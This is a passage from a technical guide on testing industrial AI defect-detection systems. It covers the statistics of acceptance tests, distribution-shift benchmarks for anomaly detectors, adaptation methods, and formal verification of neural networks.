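It has to choose between these rules before the test. Suppose it tests 149 boards, sees one miss, and then tests 87 more to try to pass under the second rule. A system with a 2% miss rate would pass this combined procedure about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

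Twelve subgroups of 149 come to 1,788 defective boards, or about 18 days of the plant's defects if every subgroup produces an equal share. A subgroup with 2% of the defects would take 75 days to reach 149. The limit on false alarms is much easier to test because the plant makes 9,900 good boards a day, an average of 825 per subgroup.

The formula also assumes that each board is a separate trial, which is often false. In one of Vieira and colleagues' tests, 240 one-second segments came from only 24 recordings, and many were so similar that the model gave them nearly the same score. If a worn nozzle leaves the same gap in the solder on ten boards in a row, the system will probably catch all ten or miss all ten. A common correction divides the number of boards by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of boards from each production run and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated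 to 1 for identical. With 150 boards, 10 from each of 15 runs, and ρ at 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the test is equivalent to one on about 41 separate boards. If the system misses none, the test shows a detection rate of only about 93%.

### The price of a no-miss rule

The calculation so far protects the plant from accepting a bad system, but it does little to protect a supplier from having a good one rejected. A system that truly detects 99% of defective boards misses half as many as the plant allows, yet it passes one no-miss test with a probability of only 0.99¹⁴⁹, or 22%. To pass in all twelve subgroups, it must detect 1,788 defective boards without a miss, which has a probability of about one in 64 million. Even a system that detects 99.9% would pass all twelve only 17% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing all twelve, a system could miss no more than about one defective board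 in 8,000, which is roughly 160 times stricter than the plant's requirement.

The supplier's risk grows with every subgroup test added, but the plant's risk does not grow in the same way. A system that is too weak in one subgroup has at most a 5% chance of passing that subgroup's test, however many others it passes.

Larger samples that permit some misses reduce it. The table gives the results for a system that truly detects 99% of defective boards, keeping the plant's own risk at 5% in each subgroup:

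| Misses permitted per subgroup | Defective boards per subgroup | Days to collect all 12 | Chance of passing one subgroup | Chance of passing all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 18 | 22% | 1 in 64 million |
| 1 | 236 | 28 | 32% | 1 in a million |
| 3 | 386 | 46 | 46% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 17 | about 1,270 | about 152 | 91% | 31% |
| 35 | about 2,320 | about 278 | 99% | 91% |

This remedy assumes only that the trials are separate and that the process stays the same while the boards accumulate. Over nine months, though, a plant may well change a supplier, a lens or a board design. A supplier could also spend the money on a better model, since the required sample shrinks quickly as the true detection rate rises above 98%.

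### Fewer subgroups, or subgroups that share information

The plant could halve the number of subgroups by merging the two lighting states. The no-miss test would then need 894 defective boards, about nine days' worth. But averaging over both states could hide a failure under old lamps. Replacing every lamp before it falls below 90% brightness is safer, because the system would then never operate under old lamps.

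A statistical model can also pool evidence across the subgroups. One kind adds together separate effects for board family, line and lighting, so it estimates five numbers instead of twelve. This requires assuming that no combination causes problems of its own, which rules out the possibility that the third board family fails only on the second line under old lamps.

A hierarchical model is more flexible. It treats the twelve miss rates as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the average, most strongly where there are few boards. Suppose results elsewhere suggest a typical miss rate of 1%, which counts in the model as 1 miss in 100 boards. A subgroup with 2 misses in 50 boards has a raw miss rate of 4%, but the model's estimate is (1 + 2) / (100 + 50), or 2%.

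That prior information, written as a Beta(1, 99) distribution, counts as 99 defective boards already tested without a miss. If the system then catches all 50 defective boards tested in a subgroup, the total rises to 149, and the statistical model gives a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 2%. The plant would need 600 defective boards for all twelve subgroups instead of 1,788.

That 95% holds only if the subgroup resembles the others. A subgroup with a true miss rate of 2% passes a no-miss test on 50 boards 36% of the time, rather than 5%. The plant tested subgroups separately because it suspected that one might be different, so it should borrow evidence from other subgroups only where it has a reason to expect similar behaviour, such as two lines with identical cameras and lamps. It should run the full test on any subgroup likely to differ. For this plant, replacing lamps early and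 using samples that permit misses require fewer assumptions than either model.

### Failures too rare to test for

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than one case in 10,000, a tester needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or about 30,000, trials without a failure. At this confidence level, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the tolerable failure rate, so it grows quickly as that rate shrinks. At 100 defective boards a day, the board plant would need 300 days to test enough boards for a single overall figure and almost ten years for separate figures for twelve subgroups.

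The same arithmetic applies to the railway limits in the previous section. Showing that a system meets a limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour requires about 300,000 failure-free hours, which 34 units could run in a year. Testing against a limit of 10⁻⁸ would take one unit about 34,000 years.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli set out the classic version of the argument in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight computer that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. A computer that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

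Butler and Finelli then examined ways engineers hoped to avoid so much testing. One was to repair bugs and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six recorded stages of bug removal. They fitted a trend line to the data and calculated that the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. Even if the trend held, finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

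Another approach was redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million and fail independently, a majority vote fails on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing by experiment that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable enough.

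The board plant would face the same difficulty if it added an electrical test after the camera. If the camera misses 2% of defects, the electrical test must catch 99.5% of those for the plant to let through only one defect in 10,000. To show this, the test must catch the defects in 598 defective boards without a miss. If the two tests fail independently, any 598 defective boards will do, and the plant can collect them in six days. If the plant can't assume independence, it needs 598 defective boards that the camera has missed, and at two a day, collecting them again takes about 300 days.

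Butler and Finelli allow one exception. A system may be testable to very high reliability if it receives inputs rarely in service but a tester can run it quickly. A camera system is a plausible candidate because a computer can replay years of photographs in hours. However, someone has to decide whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli also point out, and replaying old photographs produces no new defective boards.

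Their paper concerns conventional software, but the calculation treats the system as a black box, so it applies equally to a learned model. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the general safety standard IEC 61508 recognises this difficulty but still highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level.

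### When prior evidence can reduce the burden

The usual reply is that a tester rarely starts out knowing nothing about a system. Suppose that, before any testing, engineers can justify 90% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than one in 100,000. They need 95% confidence that it is below one in 10,000. The least favourable case consistent with this puts the 90% at exactly one in 100,000 and the other 10% just above one in 10,000. After n trials without a miss, the odds in favour of the lower rate are

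(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.99999 / 0.9999)ⁿ

Prior confidence of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, reduces the number of trials needed from 30,000 to about 8,300. With prior confidence of only 50%, the number is about 32,700, so weak prior evidence doesn't reduce the testing needed.

The prior evidence has to support a failure rate well below the target. If the engineers were only 90% confident that the system met a target of one in 10,000, the other 10% of the probability could fall on rates just above the target, which testing could hardly distinguish from rates that meet it. The evidence must also come from something other than the trials, or the plant would count the same evidence twice. And it must apply to the version the plant will use and the conditions in which that version will run. Years of good service from an earlier model count for less after retraining, because retraining produces a different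 model.

Engineers can sometimes meet these conditions for a simple shutdown device whose logic they can inspect in full. For an image model, they would have to explain why a system that typically misses one defect in 100 should be expected to miss only one in 100,000. A single miss in the 8,300 trials would also cut the confidence from 95% to about 66%, even if the engineers kept the same two rates in their calculation.

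## Testing performance when conditions change

The test result supports claims only about boards like those tested, however many the plant tests. Lamps age, suppliers change and customers tighten their standards. Each can create a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. Engineers can test how a model handles many shifts before they happen, but the right test depends on what changes.

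### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input, such as a photograph of a board, and y an outcome, such as "defective" or "good". P(x) describes how often each kind of photograph occurs, P(y) how common each outcome is, and P(y | x) how likely each outcome is for a given photograph.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example at the board plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift (covariate shift) | P(x) | P(y given x) | Ageing lamps make the photographs darker |
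| Outcome shift (label shift) | P(y) | P(x given y) | Bad solder paste triples the share of defective boards, but the defects look the same as before |
| Relation shift (concept shift) | P(y given x) | P(x) | A customer starts to reject boards with slightly tilted components |

An input shift does not change the right answer for each photograph, but the model may still get it wrong because it learnt from few or no photographs like it. Only a test on such photographs can show whether it does.

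The plant can calculate the effect of an outcome shift without any new photographs. Suppose the share of defective boards rises from 1% to 3%, while the system still flags 98% of the defective boards and 3% of the good ones. It now misses six defective boards a day instead of two. It also flags 585 boards a day, but the inspector only has time for 400. Even if the inspector examined them all, the assumed 2% error rate means about six more defective boards would be wrongly passed. About 12 defective boards a day would then leave the plant, three times what its main customer accepts, although the system still meets both of its pass marks.

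A relation shift may leave the images unchanged. When the customer starts to reject tilted components, a test with the old labels still gives the same detection rate, so an expert has to relabel some of the test boards under the new standard.

Real changes often combine these kinds. If a factory switches from leaded to lead-free solder, the photographs change because the joints tend to be duller. Dullness also becomes a less reliable sign of a bad joint, which changes the relation between appearance and quality.

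### How an average hides a new supplier

Suppose that 10% of the plant's boards start to come from a new supplier. They have the usual share of defects, but the system flags only 80% of the defective ones (all figures invented). The overall detection rate becomes

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 80% = 96.2%

The new supplier's boards make up a tenth of production but now account for two of the 3.8 misses a day, more than half. The overall rate has fallen by only 1.8 points, to 96.2%, which is still better than the 95% that the inspectors achieved before the plant had a camera system.

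Separate figures also reveal the problem sooner. The new supplier's boards include about 20 defective ones every two days. If the plant investigates whenever the system misses at least two of those 20, it will investigate 93% of the time when the true detection rate is 80%, but only 6% of the time when the rate is 98%. Detecting the fall in the overall rate to 96.2% with the same reliability takes roughly 800 defective boards, or eight days' worth. Showing that a subgroup meets the 98% mark takes at least 149 defective boards, but finding a large failure takes far fewer, so a plant with little data on a new condition should still run a small test.

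### Held-out sites, replayed conditions and injected faults

The most realistic test uses a change that really happened. Engineers leave a whole site, machine or season out of the training data and then test the model on it. A held-out winter includes all the conditions that came with it, such as dry air, less daylight through the windows and that season's products. But a single winter counts as only one trial, however many photographs it contains. If there are several sites, engineers can hold out each in turn and report the worst result as well as the average.

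A model may do poorly on a held-out site because it is unprepared for the site or because the site's products are harder to inspect. To find out which, engineers can train a second model with some of the site's data added to the training set, then test both models on the rest of the site's data. If the second model does well, the difficulty of inspecting the products doesn't explain the first model's poor result.

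Engineers can also replay recordings of rare conditions. The board plant could keep labelled photographs of repaired boards, substitute components and a failing lamp, and run every new version of the model on them. This takes little work and catches a version that fails on cases the previous one handled. It works less well for a model that steers equipment, because a recording doesn't change in response to the model's actions. If the model opens a valve that stayed closed on the day of the recording, the recorded temperatures will still be those measured with the valve closed.

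For conditions that nobody has recorded, engineers inject faults at rising severity and plot the decline in performance. They might add 0.5, 1 and 2 degrees to a temperature reading, freeze it for one, five and 20 minutes, or delete 1%, 5% and 20% of its values. At the board plant, they could photograph the same boards at several lamp settings, with these results (all figures invented):

| Lamp brightness | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
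|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.0% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 2.2% |
| 80% | 98.3% | 2.8% |
| 75% | 97.1% | 6.5% |
| 70% | 91.0% | 19.0% |

The system meets both marks down to 80%, the lower limit in the plant's statement of purpose. But at 75% it would raise more than 640 false alarms a day, too many for the inspector to keep up with. Testing only at 80% would not have shown how close that limit is to the point where performance collapses. Because the same boards were used at every setting, any difference between rows comes from the light.

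Dimming old photographs with software is cheaper than taking new ones, but it leaves out the dark corners and extra camera noise that a real ageing lamp may cause. A few real photographs at one or two brightness settings can show whether the software version is close enough. A curve of performance against brightness covers only the settings tested, whereas a mathematical guarantee, where available, covers every change within a stated range.

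Tests under changed conditions must keep the threshold the plant set for normal conditions. Many studies avoid thresholds by reporting the AUROC, the ranking measure from the bearing tests, on which guessing scores 50%. *ShiftSplit-AD* (Muhamath, 2026) shows that this measure can hide a large rise in false alarms. On clean photographs of bottles, a detector had an AUROC of 100%, and Muhamath set a threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of the good bottles. After he added noise to the photographs of good bottles, the AUROC fell to 74%, which might suggest a weakened but usable system, but at the original threshold the detector flagged every good bottle.

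### The Industrial AI Robustness Card

The *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025) gives plants a consistent way to choose and record these tests for models that use time series, such as temperatures or pressures recorded every minute. The card has fields for general information, intended use, data, evaluation and limitations, and a protocol explains how to produce the evidence for them.

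The protocol starts with engineers counting the missing values, comparing different periods, and recording the random seeds and the versions of the code and data. They divide the data by time or by batch, leaving a gap between the training and test periods because readings taken minutes apart are nearly identical. They then define the operating conditions and list the stress scenarios. Windmann and colleagues prefer scenarios taken from real batches, machines or operating regimes, and add simulated faults when data from near-failures are scarce.

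Next, engineers measure how far each scenario lies from the training data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of the training temperatures but 70% of a scenario's temperatures lie below 24°C, the distance is at least 0.4. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which readings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a sensor that always reads 2°C too high gives a distance of 2°C. Neither distance measures how much a scenario worsens the model's performance, because the model may rely little on a sensor that has shifted a lot and heavily on one that has shifted slightly.

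Engineers then run the model through every scenario and compare each performance measure, and the quality of the model's uncertainty estimates, with the ordinary test results. For simulated faults, they also plot performance against severity. Finally, they identify the scenarios where the model performs worst and decide whether to fix each weakness, monitor it or accept the risk.

Windmann and colleagues tried the card on a soft sensor, a model that estimates something slow or expensive to measure directly. Their model forecasts the concentration of penicillin in a fermentation tank, where a good forecast could replace some laboratory tests. They report that organising the data and scenarios took most of the effort and that automating the card's production afterwards was fairly simple. The case shows that engineers can complete the card, but because the tank was an industrial-scale simulation,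 the case can't show whether the stress tests predict failures in a real tank.

They also state that the card covers the model rather than the system around it, and largely leaves out explanations, security and the way people work with the model. It is not enough on its own for systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. It recommends using acceptance thresholds but does not specify any, so a plant still has to set its own.

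The card lets engineers define the operating conditions either by setting a range for each sensor or by using a statistical method to find the boundary of the training data. The second option needs care because it repeats the error of deriving the operating conditions from whatever data are available. Ranges set by process experts can reveal conditions that are missing from the data.

### How much of a falling score comes from the shift

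Product inspection offers the clearest public evidence on changed conditions. Because defects are rare, many inspection models learn only from good items and flag whatever looks different. A well-known example is PatchCore. A pretrained network converts each small patch of a photograph into a list of numbers, called features, and PatchCore stores the features of patches from good items. It scores a new photograph by its most unusual patch:

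score = the largest value, over all patches p, of the distance from p to the nearest stored patch

A change in lighting can raise a good item's score by moving all its patches away from the stored ones.

*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021), which introduced PatchCore, reports image AUROCs of 99.0% to 99.1% on MVTec AD, a public benchmark with 15 categories of products and materials. On AeBAD-S, which contains photographs of aircraft-engine blades, PatchCore scored 71.0%. In *SPARC*, Han, Chu and colleagues (2026) warn that such gaps reflect differences in the products, the defects and the difficulty of the task as well as changed conditions.

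The original blade study, *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (2023), makes it possible to separate them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained models on 521 photographs of good blades and tested them on four groups of photographs, three of which differed from the training set in a known way. MMR in the table is their own method.

| Test photographs | PatchCore, image AUROC | PatchCore, PRO | MMR, image AUROC |
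|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 75.2% | 89.5% | 85.6% |
| New background | 74.1% | 89.4% | 84.4% |
| New lighting | 74.6% | 88.2% | 88.8% |
| New camera position | 60.1% | 84.0% | 79.9% |
| Average | 71.0% | 87.8% | 84.7% |

PatchCore scored only 75.2% before anything changed, so 23.9 of the 28.1 points between 99.1% and 71.0% did not come from the shifts between training and testing. The remaining 4.2 points come almost entirely from the new camera position, which lowered PatchCore's score by 15 points. New backgrounds and lighting made hardly any difference.

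Even this comparison is imperfect, because the four groups contain different photographs and different numbers of good and defective blades. MMR scored higher under new lighting than under the training conditions, which suggests that some groups were easier than others. The drop for the new camera position is much larger than such differences, and most of the other methods' scores dropped too. Zhang and colleagues also tested PatchCore on three videos shot from new positions, where it scored 71.1%, 86.0% and 55.1%, so a good result from one new position does not reliably predict the result from another.

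PRO, short for per-region overlap, measures how well a model marks the location of defects. It averages the share of each defective region that the model highlights, so a small scratch counts as much as a large crack. PatchCore's PRO fell by only 5.5 points under the new camera position. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the score for a whole photograph depends on its highest-scoring point, so one false high score can make a good blade look defective even when the model still outlines real defects fairly well.

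Changing only one thing in an existing benchmark gives a cleaner comparison. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a version of MVTec AD with the same products and defects but new backgrounds. Popular methods lost 1.7 to 16 points on it, and their ranking sometimes changed.

### The same items under new lights

By 2025, scores on MVTec AD no longer distinguished good methods from one another. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (2025), a report by the organisers of an inspection competition, describes the dataset as nearly perfectly solved. For *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (2025), Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues built a harder successor, with more than 8,000 photographs of eight kinds of item, including transparent and overlapping objects. When they released it, no method they tested reached an average AU-PRO of 60%.

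AU-PRO is PRO averaged over many thresholds. Lowering the threshold highlights more of each defect but also more of the good surface, so the average includes only thresholds that keep the share of wrongly highlighted good pixels within a set limit. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) reports that the same output from one model scores 57.4% with a limit of 30% and 32.1% with a limit of 5%. A published AU-PRO therefore means little without its limit. The figures below all use 5%.

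The new benchmark includes a matched test of lighting. MVTec, the company that publishes it, provides one set of test photographs in regular light and another of the same scenes in varied light. MVTec keeps the answers secret and scores submissions on its own server, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test. Liang and Osorio Rivera collected these scores, including the dataset creators' own results for PatchCore and for EfficientAD-S, a faster detector:

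| Method and image width in pixels | Regular light | Mixed light | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientAD-S, 256 | 30.8% | 19.2% | 38% |
| PatchCore, 256 | 28.8% | 26.0% | 10% |
| EfficientAD-S, 512 | 40.0% | 25.3% | 37% |
| PatchCore, 512 | 41.9% | 35.8% | 15% |

At 256 pixels, a buyer who looked only at results under regular light would have chosen EfficientAD-S, which was the worse system once the lighting changed. Other methods vary even more. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that MSFlow lost 51.1% of its score in the same comparison.

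### When the measure decides which model is more robust

Liang and Osorio Rivera also compared two settings of one model, INP-Former. It summarises the normal appearance of each photograph in a few "prototypes", rebuilds the photograph's features from them and flags whatever it can't rebuild. One version used a single prototype and the other used six. For one of the changed lighting conditions, the results averaged over all eight kinds of item were:

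| Measure | Lighting | One prototype | Six prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image AUROC | Regular | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Image AUROC | Changed | 64.6% | 66.5% |
| AU-PRO | Regular | 34.4% | 32.8% |
| AU-PRO | Changed | 30.2% | 23.5% |

The version with six prototypes loses less image AUROC than the version with one and overtakes it on that measure, but it loses more than twice as much AU-PRO. The pattern recurred under most of the other lighting changes, but the evidence is limited because the researchers trained each version only once and had only four to 12 good photographs of each kind of item per lighting condition. When an item has four good photographs, a single one can change its AUROC by up to 25 points. That would shift the average over eight items by about three points, which is more than the size of the reversal in AUROC.

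A plant can avoid part of this problem by choosing a measure that fits the decision it has to make. The board plant uses its system to decide whether to send a whole board to the inspector, so it needs the detection and false-alarm rates per board at its own threshold. AU-PRO would matter if the inspector looked only at the area the system highlighted.

### Does performance in normal conditions predict performance in new ones?

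If performance under ordinary conditions predicts performance under changed ones, a plant could pick the system with the best ordinary score and skip most stress tests. The blade study offers some support for this. Its ranking of seven methods by image AUROC under training conditions closely matches the rankings under each of the three changes. The rank correlations, calculated from its published scores, are 0.96 for new backgrounds, 0.93 for new lighting and 0.89 for new camera positions, where 1 would mean an identical order. MMR came first in every group.

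These correlations depend largely on the wide range of scores, from 39% to 86% under training conditions. Methods that score poorly under those conditions also score poorly when conditions change. Methods with similar ordinary scores are much harder to rank, as with PatchCore and EfficientAD-S at 256 pixels. In the most extreme case, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one network, and the copies' nearly identical ordinary scores barely predicted their results on pixelated images.

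In *NFAD*, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) argue more strongly that leaders on ordinary benchmarks fall behind when conditions change. The Dinomaly method scored 99.7% on MVTec AD and 80.3% on the blades, while their own method scored 99.0% and 91.0%. As with PatchCore, this comparison is flawed because the blades are a harder task even without a shift. Their own method scored 90.6% on blades photographed under the training conditions, so much of its lead may come from being better at blades. We would need Dinomaly's score on those same blades to tell.

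Ordinary scores are therefore good enough for making a shortlist. The shortlisted systems will probably have similar scores, so the plant has to test each of them under changed conditions before choosing. It should also run them all in a single experiment, because published scores depend on the set-up. PatchCore's average on the blades is 71.0% in the original study, 68.5% in Cao and colleagues' study and 64.1% in Han and colleagues' study. This range is wider than the effect of most of the shifts.

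### Adapting a model to new conditions

Instead of looking for a model that copes with every change, a plant can adjust its model after a change. Han and colleagues do this with at most eight photographs of items from a new production lot that someone has confirmed to be good. At each position in the image, the method compares the features of the eight items and treats the directions in which they differ as harmless variation. It then removes that variation from every later photograph:

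corrected features = f − VVᵀ(f − μ)

Here f is the list of features at that position, μ is the average of the eight good items, and V contains the directions in which those items differ, at most seven. The correction doesn't change the network. Across seven detectors, it raised image AUROC by an average of 13.8 points on the two benchmarks with changed conditions. On two benchmarks without such changes, the average effect per detector ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The benefit also depends on the task, since PatchCore gained about 15 points on MVTec AD 2 but only 2.2 on the blades.

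The method removes both the harmless variation caused by the new conditions and the ordinary variation among good items, because it can't distinguish between them. If a defect changes the features in one of the removed directions, the detector loses part of the signal for that defect. The eight items therefore have to be good. At the board plant, eight boards taken straight from the line would include at least one defective board 7.7% of the time. If inspectors checked the boards first, at their usual 95% detection rate, that figure would fall to about 0.4%.

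*Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no confirmed good items. It adjusts the network to bring the features of new, unlabelled photographs closer to the stored features of good ones. This can also bring the features of any defects in the new photographs closer to the good ones, making the defects harder to detect. Liao and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping only the strongest matches between new and stored patches, and by adding altered copies of the new photographs to dilute the influence of the defects. Repeated faults remain a risk. If a worn nozzle left the same gap in the solder on hundreds of boards, the system could learn to treat the gap as normal.

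Other methods use no data from the new conditions. Cao and colleagues use software to alter the brightness and background of the training photographs, record how the features move, and later filter out those movements. This raised the average score on the blades from 86.7% to 91.0%. But they found that defects and changes in conditions move the features in largely the same directions, so no filter can separate the two by direction alone. In their tests, the filter weakened both by similar proportions, which left the contrast between good and defective areas almost intact.

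Muhamath assumed instead that a change in lighting affects most of a photograph while a defect affects a small part, so his filter kept only differences concentrated in a small area. It raised the average AUROC on the blades from 67.8% to 72.9%, but lowered the average from 98.9% to 91.3% on four kinds of item from MVTec AD, photographed in ordinary conditions. Despite the higher average for the blades, the AUROC fell from 88.9% to 78.0% for those broken by foreign objects such as birds or hail, while it rose for the other three types of defect.

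An adapted system can therefore perform better under new lighting but become worse at finding a particular defect. The original acceptance test results no longer apply to it, even if nobody has retrained the network. The correction by Han and colleagues does not change the network, but the same board can receive a different score after each new set of eight photographs. A system that recalibrates itself for every lot would have difficulty meeting the draft annex's condition that the same input always gives the same output.

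If the board plant adapts its system only occasionally, it can treat each adaptation as a new version and test it on defective boards not used in the adaptation. It would run the test under both old and new conditions and report the results for each type of defect. The old conditions are included because they can return when a lamp is replaced or the plant goes back to an earlier supplier.

If the system adapts to every lot, the plant has to test the adaptation procedure instead, treating each lot as one trial. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of adaptations leave the system below its pass marks takes 59 successful lots in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Each lot needs enough defective boards to judge the result, and some lots should include a repeated fault like the one from the worn nozzle. For a problem such as a dimming lamp, replacing the lamp is much cheaper.

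## Proving that small changes in the input cannot alter the output

The lamp test in the previous section covered five brightness settings, so it could miss a failure at a setting in between. A formal proof covers every input in a stated range. It treats the trained network as a fixed mathematical function and shows that no input in the range can produce a forbidden output.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) divides verification into three steps. Engineers describe the system in a precise model, state a requirement mathematically, and run a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

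### A proof by hand

Consider a tiny network that flags a board if its score is above zero:

score = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

ReLU, a very common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the inputs for one defective board are x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, and each may be off by up to 0.1. The region is then every pair with x₁ from 0.9 to 1.1 and x₂ from 0.4 to 0.6, and the property to prove is that the score stays positive.

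The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network one step at a time:

- x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7
- x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3 and 1.1 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.7
- the score lies between 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.05 and 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

This proves nothing, because the range includes negative scores. But no input in the region gives −0.05, because that would require x₁ to be 0.9 in one half of the formula and 1.1 in the other.

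A better method keeps track of how each step depends on the original inputs. Neither bracket ever falls below 0.3, so both ReLUs stay active, meaning that they pass their values on unchanged. Throughout the region,

score = (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 × (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.5

This is lowest when x₁ is as small and x₂ as large as possible, which gives 0.45 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.05. The score is therefore positive for every input in the region.

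### Splitting the region

Interval bounds can also prove the property if the region is first cut into pieces. Smaller pieces leave less room for x₁ to take contradictory values:

| Range of x₁ (x₂ from 0.4 to 0.6) | Lowest score by interval bounds |
|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.025 |
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.05 |
| 1.00 to 1.10 | 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.05 |

A larger region raises a further difficulty. If x₁ runs from 0.6 to 1.2 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.4, then x₁ + x₂ − 1 runs from −0.2 to 0.6, and its ReLU is active for some inputs but not others. The score no longer follows a single linear formula. A verifier can replace that ReLU with a straight line that never lies below it. Writing z for x₁ + x₂ − 1, the line is 0.75z + 0.15, and the score is at least

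(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 × (0.75z + 0.15) = 0.625x₁ − 1.375x₂ + 0.3

The minimum of this expression is 0.125, so the property holds again. If the minimum had been negative, the verifier could have split the problem into two cases, one where z is positive and one where it isn't. Each case has its own exact formula, and here both give a minimum of 0.2.

Large networks have many ReLUs that might switch. Splitting on one ReLU doubles the number of cases, so splitting on 300 would give more than 10⁹⁰. Verifiers therefore use a procedure called branch and bound. They calculate a quick bound first, split only where it is too loose, and discard every case in which the bound already proves the property.

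### A statistical guarantee from random noise

Bound propagation needs access to the network's internal numbers and becomes harder as networks grow. Randomized smoothing only requires running the network. It adds random noise to a photograph many times, classifies every noisy copy and takes the majority verdict. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel, and p the probability that a noisy copy receives the majority verdict. For two possible verdicts, the majority can't change for any altered photograph within the distance

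R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The formula for R comes from the most fragile network with a given p, which has a flat boundary between its two verdicts, at right angles to the change in the photograph. A change of size d lowers that network's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches one half when d equals R. Any other network with the same p tolerates changes at least up to size R.

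The guarantee is statistical because engineers have to estimate p from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all come out as "defective", the reasoning behind the no-miss rule shows with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or 99.3%. With pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and a σ of 0.1, the radius is then about 0.25, with a chance of at most one in 1,000 that this figure is too large. Using 100,000 copies, all with the same verdict, would increase the radius only to about 0.38.

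The guarantee also applies only to the majority verdict, not to the original network, so the board plant would have to classify many noisy copies of every board's photograph in production, and noise can hide a fine crack. New noise could also change a close vote on the same photograph, so a medicine maker would have to fix the noise in advance to comply with the draft annex.

### What current tools can prove

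An annual competition provides the best public evidence on exact methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools, compared with eight teams the year before in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). The main track had 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

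SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds but never splits. It solved 46% of the questions and found only 544 proofs. The gap between its results and the winner's suggests how much splitting and the winner's other refinements contribute.

The winner's results varied widely by task:

| Task | Network parameters | Time limit per question | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved |
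|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 6 minutes on average | 45 | 17 | 100% |
| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 62% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 80% |
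| Photographs, VGG-16 network | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 100% |

A question counts as solved even if the answer is a counterexample, so a high share of solved questions does not mean that the networks are robust. For traffic signs, every solved question ended in a counterexample. The number of parameters is a poor predictor of difficulty. The image transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16 but contain operations that are harder to bound, and some VGG-16 questions allow only a single pixel to change.

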